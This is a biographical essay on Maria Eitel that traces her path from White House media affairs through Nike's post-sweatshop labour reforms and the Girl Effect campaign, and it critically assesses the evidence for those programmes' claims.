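# Maria Eitel: her career from the White House and Nike to the chair of LawZero's board

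## Who is Maria Eitel, and what did she do before Nike?

Maria Eitel is an American executive who chairs the board of LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that works on AI designed to be safe from the start. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads LawZero, which announced her appointment on 15 January 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Until then she was known mainly for her work at Nike, where she was the first vice president of corporate responsibility and then founded the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect, a campaign for adolescent girls in poor countries.

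Before Nike, Maria Eitel worked in television and then in public affairs. She is not an engineer or a researcher. Public affairs, which companies often call corporate affairs, means managing an organisation's relations with government, the press and community groups. The work includes answering reporters and finding them people to interview, keeping officials informed about the organisation's plans and, if possible, friendly to them, and running donations and local programmes. People in public affairs seldom run the business itself, but they have to know it well enough to explain it to outsiders, some of them hostile, and to tell their colleagues what those outsiders want.

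### Where the facts come from

Almost everything in print about this part of her life comes from her official biography. When Nike (2004) announced her move to the Nike Foundation, it said she had served in the White House from 1989 to 1992, first as deputy director of media relations and then as special assistant for media affairs. A Stanford business school biography, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Maria S. Eitel*, uses nearly the same wording. So does the biography the White House issued in 2009, when President Obama chose her to run the federal agency for volunteer service, a post she never took up. Because all three accounts come from the same text, their agreement confirms very little.

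Youth Today, a newspaper on youth services, profiled her after her 2009 nomination, but Nike's press office would give it no background beyond her standard résumé. At least half the people the paper contacted could not comment because they knew nothing about her. Many of them came from volunteer service, where she had never worked, so their unfamiliarity is better evidence of how little coverage she had received than of her standing in other fields.

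The fullest account of Eitel's youth is "The Maria effect" (2012), an affectionate profile by Lisa Fitterman in McGill News, the alumni magazine of Eitel's old university. It relies heavily on Eitel's own memories. The evidence for her White House years is better. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library holds her office files, and the Public Papers of the Presidents include a notice of 11 June, *Appointment of Maria Solandros Eitel Sheehan as Special Assistant to the President* (1992), which uses her surname at the time. The notice also lists her earlier jobs. The White House presumably took the list from a résumé she supplied, but it includes the names of stations and programmes that later biographies describe only as commercial and public broadcasting.

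### Television, and a post in Cameroon

Eitel grew up in Everett, Washington, a pulp and paper town north of Seattle. At 15, she persuaded her parents to send her to a boarding school in Switzerland for a year. According to McGill News, she arrived at McGill University in Montréal in the fall of 1981, tried a little of everything, and earned a degree in humanistic studies.

The year of that degree is uncertain. The Public Papers of the Presidents give 1983, while the alumni magazine prints "BA'84" after her name. The notice in the Public Papers is twenty years older, which slightly favours 1983, but a student who arrived in the fall of 1981 would have had only two academic years to finish by then. A contributor's biography in The Daily Beast wrongly lists the BA as a B.S. and includes Stanford among her degrees, though she attended an executive course there.

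A class in television production made her want to be a journalist. She told McGill News that she asked Seattle's public television station for an internship that summer, learned that it had none, and sat in the lobby until the director found her something to do. She made coffee and photocopies, then did research, and began reporting her own stories after filling in for a reporter who called in sick. The story may have been polished in retelling, but the 1992 notice supports its outline. According to the notice, she worked in the news and documentary departments of KING-TV, Seattle's NBC affiliate, from 1983 to 1985, and freelanced as a reporter and producer for KCTS, the public station.

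The alumni profile also includes setbacks that the official biographies leave out. She did not get a promotion she had hoped for at an NBC affiliate. She moved back to Montréal for a job at the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, and when it fell through she translated medical supply catalogues.

Eitel then served in the economics section of the US Embassy in Cameroon, though no source gives her rank or duties. By 1987 she was an associate producer at the public station WETA-TV in Washington, working on a foreign affairs series called "World Beat". She earned a master's degree in foreign service from Georgetown University in 1988.

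Eitel next worked for the US Information Agency, the government agency that then presented American policy and life to foreign audiences. At Worldnet, its satellite television service, she was a program officer and producer for "Worldnet Dialogues", in which guests in an American studio took questions by satellite from journalists in other countries. She was also a correspondent for a news programme, "America Today". Producing there took the same skills as at WETA, but the agency was trying to convey a message. In this job she began to move from journalism into public affairs.

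### The White House

Eitel told McGill News that she got into the White House by calling day after day to ask about openings until a staff member went on leave. David Demarest, communications director under President George H. W. Bush, hired her in 1989.

Eitel joined the White House media affairs office, which works with nearly all the press outside the group of correspondents who cover the president every day and deal with the press secretary. This includes newspapers and stations outside Washington, trade magazines, and the religious and ethnic press. The White House Transition Project (2024), which compiles institutional histories of White House offices, describes media affairs staff who answer queries from local newsrooms, send out advisories about the president's schedule, book interviews and arrange satellite links. Lorrie McHugh, who supervised this work under President Clinton, recalled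 that her staff got "a lot more technical questions" than the rest of the press operation. A local or specialist reporter might ask, for example, why the president objected to one subsection of a bill.

That description draws mostly on later administrations, but the Bush archives fit it. The office used its television studio heavily in those years. According to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's summary, the files of Paul Luthringer, one of Eitel's colleagues, cover live and taped presidential appearances on local and regional news channels and on Armed Forces Radio, and teleconferences for interest groups.

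Eitel was in charge of regional, specialty and trade media. Her files, listed in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Records of the White House Office of Media Affairs*, take up a little over four feet of shelf. The folder titles include the gas tax, health care, civil rights, the balanced budget, a computer agreement with Japan, the Rio Summit on the environment, two Olympic Games, "Black Media" and "Christian Broadcasting." A folder on Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in late August 1992, suggests that she was still working in the administration in its last months. The titles show which subjects came to her, but not what she advised or whether anyone took her advice.

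Eitel probably had one job at the White House, with a promotion in rank, though her official biographies make it look like two, first in media relations and then in media affairs. The office changed its name. Budget files at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library label it "Media Relations" for fiscal 1989 and "Media Affairs" for fiscal 1991 and 1992. In April 1991 the president brought in J. Dorrance Smith, formerly executive producer of ABC's "Nightline", as his assistant for media affairs, with responsibility for the Office of Media Relations. In the notice of June 1992, Eitel was still deputy director but had gained the title of special assistant to the president, the lowest of the three commissioned ranks on the White House staff, below assistant and deputy assistant. Bush left office in January 1993, so she held that title for about seven months at most.

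Her biography also calls her an official spokesperson for the president, which is likely true in a narrower sense than it sounds. McHugh described the regional desks of her day as on-the-record spokespeople for their regions, and a deputy director in charge of regional media would have done the same. Marlin Fitzwater was Bush's spokesman for the national press. No outside source confirms the further claim that she "managed Cabinet involvement" in communications initiatives.

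Demarest, her former boss, is the only colleague on record about how well she did the work. He remembered her in McGill News, her university's magazine, as "cool under pressure, with lots of grace and good humour", qualities he thought scarce in that building. One would expect him to be kind in that setting, but he had seen her work firsthand.

### MCI, public broadcasting and Microsoft

No source like the 1992 notice covers the years from 1993 to 1997, and the evidence for them is limited to job titles. A Girl Effect biography, preserved in WikiPeaceWomen's *Maria Eitel (United Kingdom)*, lists her employers, in order, as MCI, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting and Microsoft. None of the biographies dates her jobs at MCI and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, but both must fall between her time at the White House and 1995.

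Eitel was senior manager of communications and community relations at MCI Communications, a long-distance telephone company that competed with AT&T. She was also director of public affairs at the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that distributed federal money to public television and radio stations and was meant to shield them from political pressure, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Broadcasting Board Delays Vote on CEO*. Relations with Washington were therefore a large part of the corporation's business. In 1994 the Republican leader Newt Gingrich began a campaign to "zero-out" its funding, as Current (1997), the newspaper of public broadcasting, put it. It is unclear whether Eitel held the post at the time, and no source credits her with a part in the fight.

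She joined Microsoft in 1995 as group manager for European corporate affairs. From Paris, she handled corporate, public and community affairs for its European headquarters and 24 subsidiaries, according to the Stanford biography on SourceWatch. That would have meant dealing with about two dozen governments and national presses through local offices with their own managers. No source describes any particular campaign or programme she ran. A rough modern comparison is Una O'Sullivan, a Microsoft corporate affairs manager in Paris. Her work has included social responsibility strategy, digital skills programmes and advocacy campaigns on technology policy, according to ALL DIGITAL's *Una O'Sullivan* (2023).

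Later accounts somewhat inflate this job. The Girl Effect biography says she led corporate affairs for Microsoft in Europe, and McGill News says she helped set up the European headquarters. But *John Frank*, a profile of a Microsoft lawyer published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, says Frank ran the Legal and Corporate Affairs group for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 1996. He spent his first eight years at Microsoft in the Paris headquarters. If those years ended in 2002, when he gave up the European post, the headquarters was running by about 1994, before Eitel arrived. Her title, "group manager", is the safer description. The job was senior and covered a wide territory, but it was probably in a department that someone else led.

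McGill News is also wrong, or at least imprecise, about when she left. It says Mark Parker, later Nike's chief executive, hired her eight years before a 2004 board meeting, which would mean 1996. Nike gives the date as 1998. The McGill News story also suggests a later date, since the recruiter called after a 1996 article in Life magazine and months passed before she agreed to a meeting.

| Dates | Organisation | Post |
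|---|---|---|
| 1989 to June 1992 | White House | Deputy director of media relations (later media affairs) |
| From June 1992 | White House | Special assistant to the president and deputy director of media affairs |
| Between 1992 and 1995 | MCI Communications | Senior manager of communications and community relations |
| Between 1992 and 1995 | Corporation for Public Broadcasting | Director of public affairs |
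| 1995 to 1997 or 1998 | Microsoft, Paris | European corporate affairs group manager |
| 1998 to October 2004 | Nike | Vice president of corporate responsibility |
| From October 2004 | Nike Foundation | President; later co-chair |
| Chair emeritus by January 2026 | Girl Effect | Founder and chair |
| From January 2026 | LawZero | Chair of the board |

At Nike, Eitel moved from public affairs into the overlapping field of corporate responsibility, which covers a company's policies on how its business affects workers, communities and the environment. As Nike described it in 2004, its corporate responsibility department handled labour compliance, community affairs and relations with outside groups, and worked to make all of these part of the business. Eitel had done community affairs at MCI and Microsoft, and had dealt with outsiders of various kinds since 1989. Labour compliance, which at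 Nike meant conditions in factories owned by other firms, was new to her. Nothing in the record before 1998 shows her inspecting a factory, managing a supply chain or negotiating over wages.

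## What did she change at Nike, and what did critics say?

When Nike hired Eitel in January 1998, it designed and sold shoes and clothes but owned almost none of the factories that made them. Those belonged to other firms, mostly in Asia. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) traces how the work moved from Japan to Korea and Taiwan, and then to Indonesia, China and Vietnam, as costs rose. Nike's managers at first thought that workers in these factories were not its employees and so not its responsibility. In 1992 the company adopted a code of conduct for suppliers. Two years later it began paying the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit factories against the code, according to a speech by Nike's founder and chief executive, Phil Knight, excerpted in Wilsey and Lichtig's *The Nike Controversy*.

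The child labour scandal began with soccer balls. In 1995 Nike started ordering them from Sialkot, a Pakistani city known for hand-stitching, and by autumn it knew that village contractors sometimes gave the work to children. It moved the orders to one supplier, which agreed to build monitored stitching centres and hire nobody under 18. But in June 1996 Life magazine ran a photograph of a very young boy sewing a Nike ball. Nike wrote in its first corporate responsibility report, in 2001, that "the damage was done".

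In November 1997 critics gave reporters a confidential Ernst & Young audit that a disgruntled Nike employee had leaked. It covered Tae Kwang Vina, a Korean-owned shoe factory near Ho Chi Minh City with 9,200 workers. *Nike Shoe Plant in Vietnam Is Called Unsafe for Workers* (Greenhouse, 1997) reports that the auditors found toluene, a solvent that can damage the liver, kidneys and nervous system, at 6 to 177 times the Vietnamese limit. The American limit was about four times looser, but the worst reading was still more than 40 times higher than it allowed. The auditors also found that 77% of employees had respiratory problems and that people worked 65 hours a week for about $10. Five months earlier, Nike had bought full-page newspaper advertisements quoting Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations. He had toured other factories at Nike's request and told the company it was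 doing a "good job".

The campaign against Nike, which McGill News later called an "angry boycott movement", had also reached investors. Stock analysts summarised the factory stories in their reports and began downgrading the shares, according to Literary Hub's *The Student Movements That Went Toe-to-Toe With Nike*. In the year to May 1998, the shares lost almost half their value. The labour stories were only part of the reason. *Nike's Initiative to Improve Factory Conditions* (Danielle Knight, 1998) also cites an oversupply of shoes and the Asian financial crisis.

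Some critics saw Eitel's appointment as another public relations move. *The latest spin on Nike sweatshops* (1998), a column in the alternative paper Orlando Weekly, gave her a mock award and asked how a former White House spokeswoman would hold Nike to account. It also ridiculed her for calling labour practices "a very complex issue", the only words of hers it quoted. The column is as much abuse as argument, but its main objection was reasonable, given her background in public affairs.

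### Knight's six pledges

On 12 May 1998, four months after Eitel arrived, Knight announced a set of reforms at the National Press Club in Washington. Nike's *Corporate Responsibility*, a chapter of that year's annual report, lists six:

1. **Minimum ages.** Shoe factories would hire nobody under 18, and clothing and equipment factories nobody under 16. The international standard was 15, or 14 in some developing countries.
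2. **Air quality.** Every shoe factory would meet the indoor air standards of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Factories would also switch faster from petroleum-based solvents to water-based compounds.
3. **Outside monitoring.** Non-governmental organisations would take part in factory monitoring, beginning in Vietnam, Indonesia and China, and Nike would publish summaries of the results.
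4. **Education.** Workers in shoe factories could take free middle and high school equivalency courses outside working hours. From 2002 Nike would order shoes only from factories that offered some such education.
5. **Small loans.** Nike would expand a programme of business loans for women to reach 4,000 families in Vietnam, Indonesia, Thailand and Pakistan.
6. **Research and debate.** Nike would pay for university research on responsible business and hold open forums.

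Phil Knight did not promise higher wages. Danielle Knight reported that campaigners wanted Nike to raise average pay from about $1.60 a day to $3. Medea Benjamin of Global Exchange, a San Francisco labour-rights group, welcomed the monitoring and air quality pledges but objected that Phil Knight had said nothing about a livable wage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nike's Good Start* made much the same argument.

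### What Eitel ran and what Knight decided

Knight had the authority to make the pledges, and he put his name to them. Wilsey and Lichtig write that the pledges came out of intense internal discussion. Eitel may well have taken part, but there is no record of what she proposed or opposed.

Her job was to carry them out. The new Corporate Responsibility Division combined three existing groups, for community affairs, the environment and labour practices. The labour group already had an experienced manager, Dusty Kidd, who worked at Nike from 1996 to 2006, according to the University of Delaware's *Nike & Responsibility* (2008). By 2001 Kidd was vice president for compliance, while Eitel's title was "Vice President and Senior Advisor". She was the senior figure for corporate responsibility as a whole, but Kidd was closer to the factory inspections.

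The division also had limited power over the factories. In 2001 it had just over 30 labour compliance staff for more than 700 factories in over 50 countries. The division could grade suppliers and argue for dropping them, but sourcing and production managers placed the orders. Although Nike did cut off eight factories in the year before the 1998 annual report, it weighed compliance against price, quality and delivery.

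A colleague's letter put Eitel in an awkward position inside Nike in January 1999. Joseph Ha, a Nike vice president and one of Knight's two special assistants, wrote to the Vietnamese government that labour activists had the political goal of creating a "so-called democratic society on the U.S. model". A Vietnamese government newspaper published the letter. *Nike taken to task for exec's letter* (Manning, 1999) reported that four of the more moderate American rights groups, which were still negotiating with Nike over factory monitoring, asked the company to fire or discipline Ha.

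Eitel replied, "We at Nike live in a democracy," and said the company wanted people everywhere to have the chances Americans had enjoyed. She added that Nike's lobbyist had told the Vietnamese embassy that Ha's statements did not represent the company's position. She distanced Nike from the letter but did not criticise Ha. The groups wanted more, including a statement to Vietnam that Nike valued human rights monitors. Thuyen Nguyen, one of the activists Ha seemed to have in mind, said his contacts in Vietnam would no longer help him, and Eitel's reply did not change that.

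### What happened in the factories

The best evidence of improvement concerns air quality. Dara O'Rourke, the environmental researcher who had exposed the problem by releasing the leaked audit, went back to Tae Kwang Vina in December 1998. He praised Nike for improving ventilation, using fewer hazardous chemicals and training managers in safety, but said significant problems remained, according to Sports Business Daily's *New Air for Nike Company Draws Praise for Improving Plants* (1999). Kidd, who in 1997 had called the plant "markedly better" than American shoe factories, now called it average.

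Nike used the same plant as its example in the 1999 annual report. The factory had spent about $500,000 on new ventilation and rebuilt its screen-printing area three times in six months before the air passed testing. It had cut solvent use by 67% in three years, compared with an average of 80% across Nike's shoe factories. These are company figures, but even Nike's opponents accepted that it was removing the chemicals. In *Still Waiting For Nike To Do It*, a highly critical study for Global Exchange, Connor (2001) called this "important progress". He complained, however, that Nike warned managers before it tested the air, so they could change chemicals for the day, and that it did not regularly publish the results.

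The age limits were harder to enforce. In its annual report for 1998, Nike promised "no tolerance for exception". In 2000 the BBC filmed three workers at a Cambodian supplier saying that they were under 15. The Cambodian government insisted they were of legal age. Nike and its monitors checked all 3,800 employee records and interviewed the workers whose age they doubted, but they could not be sure how old the workers were, because anyone could buy the necessary documents on the black market for about $5 each. Nike left the factory, and in its 2001 report it conceded that more cases would occur. In the same report Nike said "we blew it" about Sialkot, in Pakistan, although Knight had said in his 1998 speech that child labour had never been a problem in Nike's history.

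The education and loan programmes grew, but they reached few factory workers. By 1999, 22 of Nike's shoe factories, about half, offered courses. At the Tae Kwang Vina factory, a little over 400 of 10,000 workers had enrolled. Connor argued that most workers could not afford to give up overtime pay to attend. More than 3,200 women in Vietnam had received loans and none had defaulted, but most of the borrowers did not work in the factories. Nike funded a survey of workers' wages and spending by Dartmouth's business school, but Connor reported that the company had refused other reputable academics access to its suppliers.

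Nike had done least on outside monitoring, the issue rights groups cared about most. By Connor's count, it had contracted one non-profit organisation in three years, to audit one factory. Nike chose and paid its main auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, and designed the firm's audit programme. O'Rourke, who had watched several of the firm's audits, found "significant and seemingly systematic biases" in favour of factory owners. Connor also faulted Nike for leaving out what campaigners most wanted, which was a living wage, reasonable hours, protection for workers who spoke out, and the right to organise. He named factories in six countries where he said Nike had failed to prevent the suppression of unions.

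Knight, responding for Nike, dismissed the study and said the company had done more than any other in its industry to see that workers were treated fairly, according to The Seattle Times' *Nike chief falls short on pledge to labor* (2001). Connor was writing for an organisation that had campaigned against Nike for years, and he gave the company little benefit of the doubt. But Nike's own 2001 report largely supported his criticism of its monitoring: "How well do we do monitoring? Not well enough." Interviewers from an Indonesian university, working for a welfare project that Nike had helped to found, had uncovered widespread harassment that inspectors and auditors had missed. At Kukdong, a clothing factory in Mexico, Nike's monitors had overlooked reports of abuse and doubts about the union's legitimacy until a work stoppage in January 2001 brought both to light.

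Eitel and Kidd signed the introduction to that report, which is the fullest statement of her thinking from these years. They described corporate responsibility as "a complex set of dilemmas", such as how to pay for good factory conditions and stay profitable. "We run Corporate Responsibility like any other piece of the business," they wrote, with goals, timelines and measures. They also wanted to spread the work to design, logistics and other departments, and reported that 100 employees had taken a course on sustainability and identified several million dollars in possible savings. This managerial approach helps where good practice also saves money, as with waste, but it was less help with wages. In the report, Nike noted that a living wage had no generally accepted definition, and that some people wanted one while others thought it would eliminate jobs. Nike itself required only the legal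 minimum, though it pointed out that its Indonesian shoe factories had raised their minimum pay four times during the crisis of 1998 and 1999.

### Kasky v. Nike

Publishing such a report carried a legal risk. In April 1998 Marc Kasky, a California activist, had sued Nike under a state law against misleading advertising, arguing that the company had misrepresented conditions in its suppliers' factories. The US Constitution strongly protects statements in a public debate, even when some turn out to be wrong. It gives less protection to commercial speech, which is roughly what a company says to sell its products, and states may punish such speech when it is false or misleading. Nike said it was answering critics on a matter of public concern, while Kasky said it was reassuring customers.

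In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three for Kasky, holding that Nike's statements were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled that September, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring body made up of companies, universities and rights groups. No court ruled on whether the statements were true. The suit concerned claims Nike had made before Eitel's department existed, but it affected her work because Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public after the California ruling.

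### What Nike counted as done by 2004

When Eitel moved to the Nike Foundation in October 2004, Nike said that since 1998 it had set an environmental policy, developed internal and external factory monitoring, made corporate responsibility a larger part of the business, and adopted a target of giving 3% of pre-tax income to communities. It gave $37.3 million in fiscal 2004. Mark Parker, then president of the Nike brand, credited her and her team with "great progress".

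Some of this work predated Eitel. Nike had had an environmental department since 1993, and staff there had been pressing for a sustainability policy since 1995. Factory audits dated back to 1994. The $37.3 million measures donations of cash and products, not factory conditions. During Eitel's tenure, these efforts came together in one division and grew.

Monitoring grew the most, and Nike later opened its records to researchers at MIT, though few companies in its position had reason to do so. Locke and colleagues used audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries, field visits and over 200 interviews. One of their two main measures was the M-Audit, an inspection Nike's own staff had carried out since the summer of 2002. It scores a factory from 0 to 100 on more than 80 items, including hiring, pay and the treatment of workers. The other was a grade from A to D that local compliance managers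 had given suppliers since June 2001, based on everything they knew about a factory.

The average first M-Audit score across 575 factories was 65, with a range from about 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77 and those in South Asia 58. The 117 factories that Nike audited twice rose from an average of 64 to 70, which looks like modest progress. But among 763 factories with more than one grade, more declined (36%) than improved (22%), and 42% stayed the same.

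Locke and colleagues therefore concluded that conditions in almost 80% of these suppliers had "either remained the same or worsened". That figure is correct but makes the record look a little worse than it was, because it includes factories that kept a good grade, and more than half of all the grades were Bs. Even so, 275 factories slipped while only 165 improved. The researchers suggest that some suppliers had learned to prepare their paperwork for the M-Audit, while local staff graded what they saw on the factory floor. Tougher grading could also explain part of the decline, since Nike's compliance staff told the researchers that the company had become more demanding.

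The data came from Nike, so any bias probably runs in the company's favour. The grades begin in 2001 and the M-Audits in 2002, so neither can show whether factories were better in 2004 than before Eitel arrived. The gains in air quality at Tae Kwang Vina came before these records begin. The study does undercut the idea that more inspection was enough. By the middle of the decade Nike had about 90 compliance staff, three times as many as in 2001, yet by its own assessments many of its suppliers were no better. Outside checks remained limited. The Fair Labor Association inspected a sample of 5% of suppliers a year, and at that rate the average factory would be inspected once in 20 years.

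In *Maria Eitel*, a profile for the women's organisation Lean In, Eitel recalls reaching a "great moment where I felt I had accomplished what I came to do". McGill News credits her with helping to turn Nike from the target of a boycott into "a widely respected role model". Both accounts describe Nike's reputation more fairly than its factories. Greenhouse (2000) reported in *Anti-Sweatshop Movement Is Achieving Gains Overseas* that some labour advocates saw real gains by January 2000, including less child labour and fewer 80-hour weeks, but credited them to pressure from students and other campaigners.

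Locke and colleagues also found that factories Nike's staff visited more often had better M-Audit scores, even when the researchers left out visits by compliance officers. Their explanation, which the numbers alone cannot prove, is that production and quality specialists from outside Eitel's department were helping suppliers plan their work better. Factories that could schedule their orders had less need to force people into overtime, and those that had trained workers in new methods had a reason to treat them well enough to keep them.

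## What did the Nike Foundation and Girl Effect do, and did it work?

The Nike Foundation already existed when Eitel took it over in October 2004, and she later called it "a diamond in the rough". She rebuilt it around adolescent girls in poor countries.

By her own account, Eitel had thought of leaving Nike but instead asked the most insightful people she knew for ideas, asked each of them for three more names, and spent long periods in developing countries. At first she thought the foundation should help women. Then she decided that by the time a girl had become a woman it was too late, because she had probably left school and had several children. When her team asked to meet girls, they heard that the girls were in the fields, with the sheep or at the market, and families asked why anyone would want to talk to them. Eitel took these responses as a sign that she had found something important.

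Eitel must have decided to concentrate on girls by the time she changed jobs, because Nike said in its announcement that the restructured foundation would focus on "the world's most disadvantaged girls". According to Derry's (2019) review of Kathryn Moeller's book *The Gender Effect*, Eitel had put her proposal to a sceptical board that year, and Phil Knight approved it despite the doubts. The foundation announced its new focus on 8 March 2005, International Women's Day (Finkelmeyer, 2018, *Girls and women not a "silver bullet" for ending poverty*). That may be why *Maria S. Eitel net worth and biography* (InsiderTrades) has her starting at the foundation in March 2005, five months after Nike said the move took effect.

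### The girl effect argument

Eitel wanted to go beyond the familiar case for sending girls to school. She recalled telling people that she meant "girls as a driving force of economic change on the planet". The argument has five steps, with figures from Rainmakers TV's *Maria Eitel, Nike Foundation (CGI 2010)*, a summary of the foundation's case.

1. At about 12, a girl in a poor country may soon leave school, marry or become pregnant, and none of these is easy to reverse. Swan Paik of the Nike Foundation spoke of "irreversible trap doors", according to Carnegie Council's *Swan Paik on Nike Foundation and the Girl Effect* (2011).
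2. If she stays in school, she marries later and has a smaller family. With seven or more years of education, she marries four years later and has 2.2 fewer children.
3. She earns more and spends most of it on her family. An educated girl reinvests 90% of her income in her family, while a boy reinvests 35%.
4. Her children are healthier and better educated, so the benefit passes to the next generation.
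5. Across a whole country, the gains add up to economic growth. When 10% more girls go to secondary school, the economy grows by 3%.

The foundation concluded from this that money spent on girls early in adolescence reduces poverty more than money spent elsewhere. This comparison needs more evidence than the separate steps in its reasoning, because a programme could help girls a great deal and still do no more good than one for boys or adult women.

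Moeller, an education researcher, looked for the source of the 90% figure and found only institutions citing one another, according to The Story Exchange. This does not prove the number false, but nobody should have used it as evidence.

The claim behind it is partly right. Several decades of research have found that families spend more on children's food and schooling when the income goes to women, according to the National Academies' review *Women's Empowerment, Population Dynamics, and Socioeconomic Development* (2025). In South Africa, for example, pensions paid to women greatly improved their granddaughters' nutrition, while pensions paid to men had no similar effect. For grandsons, it made little difference who received the money. The evidence on women's power more generally is weaker. A review of 62 studies on women's empowerment and child nutrition found that more than 80% of the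 associations with stunting and wasting were not statistically significant.

The campaign's growth figure resembles a World Bank estimate from 1999, in which a 1% increase in girls' secondary education raised annual income per head by 0.3%. Multiplying both numbers by ten gives the campaign's figure. The estimate came from a simulation covering 100 countries, so it is much less direct evidence than a trial of a programme.

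### The money and the films

In 2008 the Nike Foundation and the NoVo Foundation, run by Warren Buffett's son Peter, together pledged $100 million to help organisations working with girls and young women in poor countries. Peter Buffett said Eitel was a key factor in starting the effort, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nike Foundation President Nominated to Head National-Service Agency* (2009). By September 2011 the Nike Foundation was funding more than 80 programmes on issues such as education, violence, child marriage and pregnancy. Derry reports that Nike put more than $100 million into the work over the decade to 2015, and that other foundations added over $70 million.

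The foundation launched the Girl Effect campaign in 2008 and promoted it with short films made for sharing online. TED named one of them, "The Clock is Ticking", among its ten "Ads Worth Spreading" in March 2011, according to CHISE's *Girl Effect*. The film's title fits the campaign's message that there is little time to reach a girl before adolescence closes off her choices. Another campaign line, "invest in a girl and she will do the rest", was memorable, but critics later thought it put too much pressure on the girls.

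### The 2009 nomination

On 21 April 2009 President Obama announced that he would nominate Eitel to run the Corporation for National and Community Service, the federal agency responsible for AmeriCorps and other volunteer programmes. The job would have been much larger than her one at the Nike Foundation. The agency had a budget of $1.19 billion, which might rise to as much as $6 billion within five years, according to Youth Today's *Obama's Swoosh Shot* (2009). The foundation's portfolio was $55 million, according to one of its campaign reports from around this period.

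She withdrew a month later. The New Service's *Maria Eitel Withdraws her Name from CNCS Chief Consideration* (2009) reported that the agency's acting chief executive, Nicola Goren, told staff on 22 May that the White House had given "a previously unknown health condition" as the reason. CBS News' *National Service Pick Withdraws Nomination* reported that she would stay at the Nike Foundation. Some critics told Youth Today that her work there had covered up Nike's use of sweatshops, but neither Goren's message nor the CBS report links her withdrawal to such criticism.

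### Girl Hub

In February 2010 the Nike Foundation and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) set up Girl Hub. It aimed to persuade governments and donors to take more account of girls, and to learn from girls what would help them. It worked from DFID's London headquarters and opened offices in Rwanda and Nigeria. Eitel helped start discussions with the Rwandan government, and from September 2011 she sat on Girl Hub's board of trustees.

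British taxpayers funded most of Girl Hub through DFID, which committed £12.8 million, or 82% of the total. The Nike Foundation committed £2.8 million, mostly in staff time and other help rather than cash. Of the £2.9 million Girl Hub had spent by the end of August 2011, only £140,000 came from the foundation's contribution. The partners explained the split by noting that the foundation had only £23 million in assets in 2010, while DFID had a yearly budget of about £8 billion.

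The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), which scrutinises British aid, was not satisfied with that explanation. In its March 2012 review, *Girl Hub*, it said DFID should also have considered what Nike the company might gain. ICAI rated the project amber-red, the second lowest of four ratings, which meant it was not performing well and needed significant improvements.

The worst failing was that Girl Hub had no child protection policy, although its staff filmed adolescent girls and took some abroad to meet officials. ICAI found no evidence of abuse or mismanagement but called the omission serious. Budgeting was poor too, and Girl Hub had no clear way of choosing between projects. The Nike Foundation was formally responsible for the grant, so these failings reflect on Eitel as its president. They also reflect on DFID, which had not checked the foundation's policies and systems properly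 before handing over the money.

Girl Hub earned a better grade, green-amber, only for impact, and most of that impact was on DFID itself. DFID's offices in Rwanda, Nigeria and Ethiopia had set aside £17 million for work with girls, not counting £14 million for Girl Hub's own Ethiopian branch. ICAI could not tell how much of this DFID would have spent anyway. The measurable effect on girls was still limited. In Rwanda, a six-month pilot called 12+ had given 600 girls mentoring and life-skills lessons, and a free magazine, *Ni Nyampinga*, was meant to reach 45,000 girls, a tenth of its target group.

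ICAI's main recommendation was to reconfigure Girl Hub around the difference it would make to girls. DFID only partly accepted this, preferring to sharpen the project through its normal annual reviews (DFID, 2013). In a later follow-up, ICAI found that governance and financial management had improved significantly and that Girl Hub had produced a "Girl Safety Toolkit". But people who dealt with Girl Hub were still confused about who did what, and some staff and charities doubted that it had enough expertise in development.

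### The "Girl Effect Dividend"

The campaign's most impressive numbers came from a World Bank working paper, *Measuring the Economic Gain of Investing in Girls* (Chaaban and Cunningham, 2011). It estimated what 14 developing countries lost because girls left school early, had no job or became pregnant as teenagers, though data were not available to make every estimate for every country. The paper's opening acknowledgements name no funder, but the Nike Foundation said in a press release that it was a funder (*New World Bank Data and a Clinton Global Initiative Commitment Seek to*, 2011).

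Chaaban and Cunningham did not test any programme. They modelled how much more girls would earn if their lives had gone differently. For schooling, the calculation was roughly this:

$$E = \sum_s N_s \sum_{t=1}^{45} \frac{w_{s+1}(t) - w_s(t)}{1.06^t}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of girls who stopped at a given level of schooling, $w_s(t)$ is what women with that schooling earn in year $t$ of their working lives, and $w_{s+1}(t)$ is what women with the next level earn. The model adds up the difference over 45 years, giving later earnings less weight, and compares the total with one year's national income.

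Burundi had the largest result. If its girls had finished secondary school, their extra lifetime earnings would have equalled 68% of a single year's GDP. Spread evenly over 45 working years, this total comes to about 1.5% of that one year's GDP annually. In India and China, the lifetime total was under half a percent of a year's GDP.

The model assumes that a girl who left school would have earned as much as those who stayed, had she stayed too. But those who stay may be more able or come from better-off families, and wages may fall when many more educated people look for work. The paper's abstract gives a top figure of 54% after adjusting for both problems. That may be too high, because a table in the paper shows 46% for Burundi after adjusting only for the effect on wages. When the model instead assumes that early leavers would have earned 20% less than girls who stayed, the gain from finishing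 primary school disappears almost everywhere.

The estimates for teenage pregnancy are weaker still. Chaaban and Cunningham had no separate wage data for teenage mothers, so they used young women's average earnings for those who had given birth early and adult women's average earnings for those who had waited. They assumed the gap would last for 45 years. But young women generally earn less than older women whether or not they have children, so part of this supposed cost of pregnancy is due to age. The lifetime cost in Uganda was 30% of a year's GDP by this method, but no more than 2% by an alternative based on American research into mothers' pay. Chaaban and Cunningham reasonably thought the American evidence a poor guide to developing countries, but that leaves the true figure very uncertain.

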